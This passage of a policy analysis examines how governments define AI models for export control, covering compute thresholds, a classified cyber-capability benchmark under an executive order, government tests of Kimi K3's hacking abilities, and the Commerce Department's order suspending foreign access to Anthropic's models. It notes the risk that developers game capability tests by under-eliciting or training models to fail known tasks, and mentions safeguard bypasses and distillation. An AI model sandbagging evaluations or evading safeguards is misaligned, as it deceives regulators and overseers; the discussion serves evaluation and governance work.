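The 9.6 × 10^25 model in the earlier example would have been free of the American control, but it is nearly ten times the European threshold. The European rule is still not stricter overall, because the AI Act does not stop a company whose model exceeds 10^25 from selling it in Europe or sending the weights abroad. Under the American control, a company whose model exceeded 10^26 might have been unable to send the weights to a customer in Poland. However, a model stays in the European systemic-risk class even if its weights are published, although publication exempted it from the American control.

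Overestimating a model's capability from its training compute also has much milder consequences under the European rule. The developer has to do some unnecessary testing and can contest the classification. Under 4E091, the same error could have shut the developer out of a foreign market, and the only exemption for a closed model above 10^26 operations was the comparison with published models.

### How well compute predicts capability

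Most of the evidence for using compute as the measure comes from research on scaling. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces this research's influence on policy. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found that performance improves predictably as models and datasets grow, and OpenAI extended the finding to the type of network behind today's language models. Later work on a family of models called Chinchilla showed that the performance a developer gets from a fixed compute budget depends on how it divides the budget between parameters and data. Compute came to look like a single measure of how advanced a model was.

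This research mostly measured how well models predict text. Officials writing export controls need to know whether a model can find a flaw in a power company's software or help someone make a pathogen, and a smooth improvement in prediction does not show when models will gain those abilities. Some researchers have reported that certain abilities appear suddenly in larger models and could not have been forecast from smaller ones. Gupta and Reddie think these reports encouraged officials to look for a threshold that nobody should cross. But if abilities do appear suddenly and unpredictably, it is hard to know in advance where to set that threshold.

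The relation between compute and performance also depends on everything else staying the same, as BIS acknowledged when it referred to a fixed architecture. Developers constantly change their architectures, data and training methods. Gupta and Reddie cite two Chinese models they describe as state-of-the-art, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, both trained on chips that complied with American export controls.

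DeepSeek has published enough detail to apply the formula. The base model behind R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, not counting the later training that turned it into R1. This is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. ECCN 4E091 would not have covered R1 anyway, because DeepSeek published the weights, but a closed model of the same quality would have fallen below the threshold.

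DeepSeek's efficiency does not disprove the general relation between compute and capability. A developer with DeepSeek's methods and thirty times the compute would presumably have produced a better model, and BIS attributed the lead of closed models in early 2025 partly to their greater compute. Compute is probably a fair guide to the relative capability of models that similar laboratories trained at about the same time. It is a much worse guide across several years, or between a laboratory with excellent methods and one with ordinary methods, and an export control has to work in those cases too.

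Improvements after training widen the gap between a model's performance and its official compute count. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute. With a single fivefold improvement, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. If the improvement involves no further training, the official count stays at 2 × 10^25.

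A user can also use more compute when running the model, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and choose the best. None of this counts as training, so a government that measures only training compute would treat two copies of the same weights identically, even if a student runs one on a laptop and an intelligence agency runs the other in a large data centre. The agency may get much better results from its copy because of chips that the model's exporter knows nothing about.

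Distillation is a problem even with BIS's rule on synthetic data, because the rule depends on developers honestly reporting where their data came from. A company that secretly collects outputs from another developer's model through ordinary customer accounts is unlikely to declare them. Even a developer that wants to comply may not know how much compute was used to train the source model.

BIS also did not require independent measurement of training compute. Exporters would have calculated their own totals, and in a case like the 400-billion-parameter model, a 5 per cent disagreement about what to include would decide whether they needed a licence. Officials could check a declared figure against data-centre records to find a very large discrepancy. They would have much more trouble detecting a small one, or checking the figure of a foreign developer that trained its model in several places.

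### Small models with military uses

Gupta and Reddie raise a more basic objection, that the danger of an AI system depends on what it can do and how people use it. They propose defining AI weaponisation by intent and capability. In their view, American officials never settled on the harm they wanted to prevent, so compute gradually became the objective instead of a rough sign of risk.

Their best examples are small military systems. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which have roughly a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200 data-centre chip. By the 6ND estimate, a model with 10 million parameters would need more than 10^18 pieces of training data to reach 10^26 operations, far more than any plausible training run would use.

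Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin built to train a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Finding objects in images is a narrow task, and a developer can train a useful model for it on ordinary hardware. The specialised images are probably harder to get than the chips, and a compute threshold does not control them.

These cases show that a compute threshold cannot serve as a general control on military AI, but they are weaker evidence against using one to identify core models. A detector that recognises warships is not a building block for many applications, and a government that wanted to restrict it could describe its function in a separate entry on the control list. The Ukrainian models would be false negatives only if the rule were meant to catch every dangerous system. BIS aimed only to control the most advanced general models,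 although it justified this by citing threats, such as cyberattacks and weapons development, that smaller systems can also contribute to.

Defenders of compute thresholds can also reply that compute is only a first filter, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* would use it only that way. A filter is needed because nobody has the staff to test hundreds of thousands of models for dangerous abilities.

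This is a good defence of using compute, but it does not justify ECCN 4E091 as BIS wrote it. A filter selects models for closer examination, whereas under 4E091 reaching 10^26 operations was enough by itself to require a licence and, for most of the world, to trigger a presumption of denial. The entry's only performance test compared models with published ones, and it too ultimately relied on compute. A rule that used compute as a filter would require developers to have models above the threshold tested, and would restrict exports only if the tests found something dangerous. It would also need a way to examine suspicious models below the threshold, which the European Commission has under EU law but 4E091 lacked.

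### Withdrawal

Exporters were supposed to comply with the main parts of the rule from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS enforcement staff not to enforce it, and the department promised a formal notice and a replacement, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) reported. Earlier export rules stayed in force.

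According to Gupta and Reddie, the department criticised the rule as a burden on industry and harmful to diplomatic relations, but did not address the misuse it was meant to prevent. They take this as evidence that a compute threshold is easy to abandon because it was never tied to a specific harm. Their argument is partly persuasive, since officials could drop the 10^26 threshold without explaining which dangerous ability they were now willing to export. But the new administration objected to much more than the definition of a model, including the worldwide licensing of chips, and might well have withdrawn the rule even if its definition had been better.

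The formal notice took another 18 months. In the meantime, ECCN 4E091 stayed in the published regulations, but BIS declined to enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear which parts of the rule were still valid. BIS rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few of the chip provisions but removed the entry for model weights.

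The Bureau of Industry and Security said the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so there is no enforcement record to show how developers would have counted their operations, how many would have stopped just short of 10^26, or whether officials could have caught a false figure.

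## Defining the controlled model by measured capability

A government can also control a model because tests show it can do something dangerous, regardless of how much computing power its developer used. This avoids the errors of using compute as a proxy, but someone has to design the tests, run them and decide what score is too high.

The United States adopted this approach in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order created the category "covered frontier model" for AI models whose hacking abilities reach a classified threshold. The category is not part of the export control system, but it is the closest American officials have come to defining a model by what it can do.

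### Turning an ability into a test

The regulator first has to choose which capability to measure. Executive Order 14409 deals only with cyber capabilities, whereas President Biden's order also covered weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control. Hacking is probably the easiest of these to test, because a model either takes control of the target computer or fails to, and testers can build a disposable target. They cannot safely grow a pathogen to see whether a model's instructions work, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the model's answers to laboratory questions.

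The regulator then needs tasks that stand in for the ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as attacking a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. The 70 tasks in the paper's comparison range from 18 that a technically minded beginner could usually solve to eight at the level of someone with over ten years' experience. AISI's "cyber ranges" are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses, in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself.

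The choice of tasks can change which models a rule covers. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the ranges, it only matched the older Opus 4.5. A rule covering every model at least as good as Opus 4.6 would therefore include GLM-5.2 if capability were measured on the narrow tasks, but not if it were measured on the ranges.

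The pass mark can be a fixed level, such as taking over a simulated network at least once in ten attempts, or a relative one, such as matching the best model on the market. As with a compute threshold, the choice depends on whether the aim is to stop terrorists or to protect a technological lead.

Test conditions matter as much as the pass mark. Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding in a single attempt, and testers allow n independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is:

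P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts, 65 per cent in ten and over 99 per cent in 50. The regulator therefore has to fix the number of attempts, along with the amount of text the model may process, the tools it may use and whether its safeguards are on. AISI allowed five attempts at each narrow task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the same closed models were the closest match for the open ones. This is only one check, but it suggests that comparisons between models may change less with test conditions than absolute scores do.

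Finally, the regulator has to decide when to test again. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), an AI governance consultant argues that any threshold needs a way to detect important changes after the main training. Rerunning the tests is fairly cheap. One attempt at a range, capped at 100 million tokens, cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, so ten would cost about $850. Building realistic tests and hiring people who can interpret them will probably cost far more.

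### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA conducts electronic espionage, and CISA helps to protect civilian networks. The three bodies had to consult several White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department, but BIS has no named role.

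The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The determination could mean setting the threshold or deciding which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as covering both, and objects that the same official should not write the standard and judge models against it.

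Designation leads to a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and they can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before even a limited release, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. A company that started with a limited release could therefore wait longer than 30 days between giving the government access and selling the model to everyone.

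The order also treats these models as useful for defence. It directs CISA to make it easier for government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered models where appropriate.

Developers cannot refuse a designation, even if they decline to hand over the model. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides using a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA would have trouble testing an unreleased model without its developer's help, though it could test a released one as an ordinary customer. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers refuse to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

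Under a final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Just Security points out that the order could not have created such a requirement anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow one. The clause limits only what officials can claim section 3 allows. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including ECRA.

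So a covered frontier model does not need an export licence merely because the NSA has designated it, and a model without the designation could still need one. The Commerce Department used its separate export powers against Anthropic ten days after the President signed the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. That reasonably describes the pressure on developers, who had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased officials. But the designation is still not a legal test for exports, and nobody has shown that officials used the classified benchmark in either case.

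### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by its deadline of 1 August. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) notes that the order classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The official replied that the lack of classification did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" the framework. On 4 August, officials went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House had still not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

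Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the August briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, participants would store the model in a high-security environment, restrict employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

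If this account is right, the framework's definition differs considerably from the order's, whose only condition is a cyber threshold. The framework adds a relative condition, so a model capable of attacking a hospital could fall outside the category because a competitor's model was better. The framework also requires a model to be closed-source, which has nothing to do with capability. That requirement suits a voluntary review before release, but it would make little sense in an export control, because publishing a model's weights does not make the model less capable.

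Officials may yet change this. At the same briefing, they told companies they were considering whether to include open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. Some companies that work with these models would apparently welcome a way to take part. Fortune (2026) found that they were unsure whether they could submit models, and some feared customers would prefer closed products that appeared to have government approval.

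Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is also unclear who the trusted partners are and whether they can include foreign governments. This matters for exports because giving an allied government early access would send a model's most sensitive abilities abroad before the public had seen them.

It is also unclear whether the programme has started. In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said "We want access to all the models", but did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) adds that the NSA was already experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos. The NSA therefore wants to use the models and also decides which ones are dangerous. Since designation comes with a request for early access, the agency has some reason to prefer a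 low threshold.

### A public example: Kimi K3

Outsiders cannot see the NSA's benchmark, but they can read a similar assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It was published on 23 July and updated on 12 August.

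The agencies used two tests. The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Testers give the model a known flaw and measure how far it gets in turning the flaw into a working attack. Early milestones include crashing the program. Later ones include reading and changing its memory at will, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses on the target.

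The second was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
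|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the range | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best models |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarises a newspaper report. The other figures come from the agencies, which concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models but could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if directed to and given initial access.

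The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed-weight models, because refusals would have hidden what those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore reflect underlying abilities and may overstate the difference in what ordinary customers could get, because an American company's customers would use a version with safeguards on, which might refuse the same request.

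These results would be enough for some decisions but not others. The gap on ExploitBench is too wide to be an accident of a few tasks, so we can be fairly sure that Kimi K3 ranks below the best American models. We can be much less sure what Kimi K3 cannot do. Even if the 41 flaws were a random sample, a model that could fully exploit 7 per cent of such flaws would still have about a 5 per cent chance of failing on all of them. They are not a random sample, because they all come from one piece of software, V8, and a model that does badly on V8 might do better against the control system of a power station.

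Ten attempts at the range also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. One success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rule were "at least one takeover in ten attempts", Kimi K3 would meet it. But if its true rate is 10 per cent, the same test would miss it about a third of the time, so whether it needed a licence would depend on luck. A regulator could reduce this problem by running many more attempts when a model is near the threshold.

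The average step reached is also hard to interpret. TechInformed notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 does not mean that Kimi K3 had done just over half the work.

The agencies also combine results into an overall score, using a method inspired by item response theory, a statistical technique that can account for the difficulty of each task. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model with an even chance of success would rise to odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. The agencies can use the score to compare models that took different sets of tests. Kimi K3's score has an unusually wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The agencies ran fewer tests than usual because of how the model was hosted.

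The range is also easier to attack than a real network. It has no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route to the end existed. A takeover of the range shows that a model can carry out a long series of attack steps, but not that it could do so against a well-run bank.

A rule based on arbitrary code execution would leave Kimi K3 uncontrolled, while one based on taking over a simple network might cover it. The reported American definition would exclude it either way, because it is neither closed-source nor state-of-the-art. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models.

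### Problems for a developer and a licensing office

A capability score describes a model together with the tools and instructions that the testers gave it. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also could not always tell whether a model got stuck on a range because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. A customer may be able to fix the second problem with better scaffolding.

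A developer has even less reason to search hard for its model's most dangerous abilities if a high score triggers a licence requirement. It could use weak prompts, allow few attempts and honestly report a low result. A capability rule therefore needs either outside testers or detailed instructions on how thoroughly to test. A compute rule is less vulnerable to this problem, because a developer cannot lower the number of operations by putting less effort into counting them.

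If an exporter sends a model's weights abroad, the relevant capability score is the one measured with safeguards off. If it only sells access through its own servers, customers get the model with safeguards on, and the regulator would also want to know how easily someone can bypass them. The same model may therefore need two classifications.

Even a thorough test of one model can miss what several models can do together. De Mooy argues that dangerous abilities increasingly come from systems of AI agents that share information and use one another's tools, and she wants reviews to cover whole systems. That is difficult for an export control because the customer may assemble the system abroad, long after the developer has tested and shipped its part.

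A developer also cannot know its model's score until the model can be tested. By then it may have hired foreign researchers, copied early versions to a data centre abroad and promised the product to overseas customers. Companies have told the administration that they want to know early whether a model is likely to qualify, yet officials have reportedly asked for versions as close to release as possible. An export rule would need to cover the period before results are available, for example by treating every model above a certain amount of compute as controlled until its developer has them.

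Tests also become too easy, which is known as saturation. The Last Ones, a 32-step range, is one example. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises AISI's test of an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. The model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. By the time of the Kimi K3 report, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed it and the leading American models were averaging 28.5 steps, which leaves little room to measure improvement in next year's models.

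Saturation, when every good model passes a test, is a bigger problem for a relative pass mark than for a fixed one. A saturated test can't identify state-of-the-art models, but it can still identify models that can take over a weakly defended network. As more models pass and become controlled, the licensing office has to handle more applications, and may find that it is restricting something foreign customers can easily get elsewhere. Officials could replace the test with a harder one, but this would release models that were controlled the week before and are still just as dangerous.

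### Should the threshold be secret?

De Mooy points out that American rules have for decades included published figures for encryption key length and computer performance, while the government kept its own assessment methods classified. She thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the model will need review. At a minimum, she wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the decision process.

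If the threshold were secret, an exporter could not classify its own model. BIS would have to inform each company individually, so a control based on the present designation would work much like a series of is-informed letters. It would also conflict with Congress's policy that people outside the government should clearly understand which items are controlled.

Secrecy affects companies unequally. Large developers attended the briefings and commented on drafts, but a small company may not know that its model is close to the threshold. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Publishing the framework would not by itself reveal the threshold, which is part of a separate classified process, but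 smaller companies would at least know how to ask about it.

Outside researchers may also have less published information about models to work with. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd raised the matter in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). CAISI still published the Kimi K3 assessment in July, so any pause was short or incomplete.

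The administration has not explained why it is keeping the framework private, but there are serious arguments for a secret benchmark. A good cyber test may include flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. It could also show foreign intelligence services which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, and perhaps which ones it uses. Developers could also game a public test by training a model to do badly on the known tasks without removing the underlying ability, or by stopping improvements just below the threshold.

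These are good reasons to hide the test tasks, but weaker reasons to hide the ability being tested or the threshold score. Officials could announce, for example, that they will designate any model that takes over an unseen network of about 20 computers in three of ten attempts. This would tell an attacker very little. A developer might respond by making its model worse at hacking, which is what the government wants. If it only trained the model to fail familiar tasks, testers would probably catch it by using new ones. A published threshold would still help someone who wanted to combine several models that each fell just short of it, so officials would need the power to act on models below the threshold in unusual cases.

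De Mooy suggests a compromise in which developers would know from a public measure of compute or capability that they face review, and classified tests would decide the outcome. Developers would also receive a written explanation, with only narrow deletions for security, and could appeal to a different authority. The Federation of American Scientists would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards independently. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding. They could check a classified test for mistakes without making it public, although the review would take longer and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

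## What counts as exporting a model: weights, access and outputs

A government that has chosen which models to control must also decide which acts need a licence. This is easy for a machine tool, which either leaves the country or stays. A hosted model can stay on a server in Virginia while a customer in Toronto uses it, and lawyers disagree about whether the company running it has exported anything. The question became urgent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models.

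### Four things a rule could control

A rule could apply to a model's weights, to the model as a form of "technology", to remote access or to individual outputs.

| Target of the rule | What a user abroad receives | Who the exporter is |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the files, which the user can run and alter without the developer | Whoever sends the files |
| The model as "technology" | Whatever the rule counts as the model, such as the weights or the know-how behind them | Unclear until the rule says what the model includes |
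| Remote access | Answers to requests, while the weights stay on the provider's servers | The company that lets the user in, which may not be the developer |
| Individual outputs | A particular text, program or design | Most likely the company that runs the model |

Weights fit the existing rules best. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the actual technology item. A developer that emailed its weights to a company in Japan would clearly have exported something. But developers of closed models don't send the weights to ordinary customers, so a control on weights alone would leave nearly all foreign use of those models unrestricted. It would mainly affect foreign employees who work on the models in the United States. Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry officials.

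Export law uses "technology" for information needed to develop, produce or use something else. For example, the drawings for a turbine blade are technology, and the blade is a commodity. Anyone who calls an AI model technology should therefore be able to name the item it is needed for. The Commerce Department did not name one in its June letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm adds that the letter would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, so its drafters were almost certainly not thinking of today's AI.

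Remote access gives a foreign customer "access to capability rather than possession of technology", according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The customer can use the model but can't copy it, remove its safeguards or keep it after the provider closes the account. A government that changes its mind can therefore cut off access, but it can't recall weights. Almost everyone abroad who uses a closed model does so through remote access, so a control on access affects far more people than a control on weights.

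It can be hard to say who the exporter is when users get access to a model rather than its weights. Anthropic sells its models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a customer may build an application for clients in other countries. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that the developer of a closed model is the exporter if it also runs the model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. When one company develops the model, a second hosts it and a third puts it in an app, each controls part of what the user gets. Reddie finds that many developers want the duties to fall mainly on users and downstream companies, while officials increasingly see access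 itself as the transfer that matters.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees.

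The is-informed letter required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. It used the EAR's definition of a foreign person, which excludes US permanent residents but includes companies incorporated outside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

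The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems also lost access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country in this position can be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

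The two sides gave different accounts of how this came about. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and had used export controls only after the company refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fortune's source said the government had never previously told the company of a national security threat, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic also argued that the ability at issue was already widely available. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had matched what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed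 a letter supporting its position.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex listed more than 100 organisations, all American. The letter did not mention Fable 5. For the next four days, selected users could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, which was built for the public, stayed offline. This is reasonable if the danger depends on who is using the model, since officials had approved the recipients, but it means the export restriction no longer followed from what the model could do.

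Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. His third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the requirement for both models and expressly included deemed exports. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day and was still working with officials to widen access to Mythos 5.

By then Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to report serious safeguard failures quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that Anthropic had also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. That data might let the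 company obey a similar order without shutting out Americans.

### The two legal grounds

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on is section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The provision suits the government's purpose fairly well because it does not depend on a particular foreign country or a military user.

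The doubts about this ground are mostly procedural. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before treating the models as an emerging technology (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The government could answer that interim controls exist for cases where there is no time to finish that process. But a control on an emerging technology should presumably describe the technology, and two product names don't describe it well.

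The other provision is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, an end-use control. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because they pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The is-informed mechanism came from this provision, and critics find it hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban.

The order has drawn three main objections. First, the regulation concerns a set of named countries, but the order applied to Canada and Norway as well as China. Second, the regulation is limited to military-intelligence users and uses, while the order covered every foreign lawyer, teacher and programmer. Third, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would support, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the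 Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) notes that the department has typically sent these letters about dealings with particular suspect customers. Even the 2022 letter to Nvidia covered only two destinations.

The government's best answer is the risk of "diversion". A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account that appears to belong to someone in Norway, so a ban limited to China would be easy to avoid. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities provide a basis for the finding of risk. Semafor reported that officials were also worried that some partners with earlier access to Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China. However, an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company.

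This answer has no obvious limit. Almost anything sold online could reach a hostile government through a third country, and if that were enough to justify a worldwide ban, the regulation would hardly need a list of countries. The ban was also a poor defence against diversion. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, observes that the order did not prevent an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner. The risk of diversion is a good reason to check accounts more carefully, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone who lacks an American passport or green card.

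Defenders could also read the two provisions together, arguing that the emerging-technology power justifies the worldwide scope and the military-intelligence rule authorizes the letter. That reading is possible, but it works only if both claims are right, and it still assumes that using the models counts as exporting them.

### Is access an export?

BIS had already said, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that giving foreign customers remote access to ordinary software on a server is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. BIS can change its advice, but a letter to one company is an odd way to do so when thousands of others have built their businesses on the old interpretation.

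The legal argument depends heavily on the meaning of "release", especially for foreigners inside the United States. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review argues that a Fable user receives neither. The user types a request and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

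Harvard Law Review also draws an analogy with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read. Under the EAR, giving a foreign person in the United States a program's source code can be a deemed export, but giving them its object code is not. This holds even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with slow and difficult work, reconstruct the source code from the object code. By the same reasoning, giving someone access to a model should not count as a controlled release just because they could learn something about the model from its answers.

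This analogy is strongest for users inside the United States. Sending object code abroad can still be an export, because it transmits an item out of the country. For users overseas, critics need the simpler argument that the provider has not sent them the model in any form.

The government can reply by pointing to distillation. A foreign laboratory that trains on enough of a model's answers may produce a model with many of the same abilities, even though nobody sent it any weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models in this way. Members of Congress share the concern, and CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported on a proposal for federal guidance against such campaigns.

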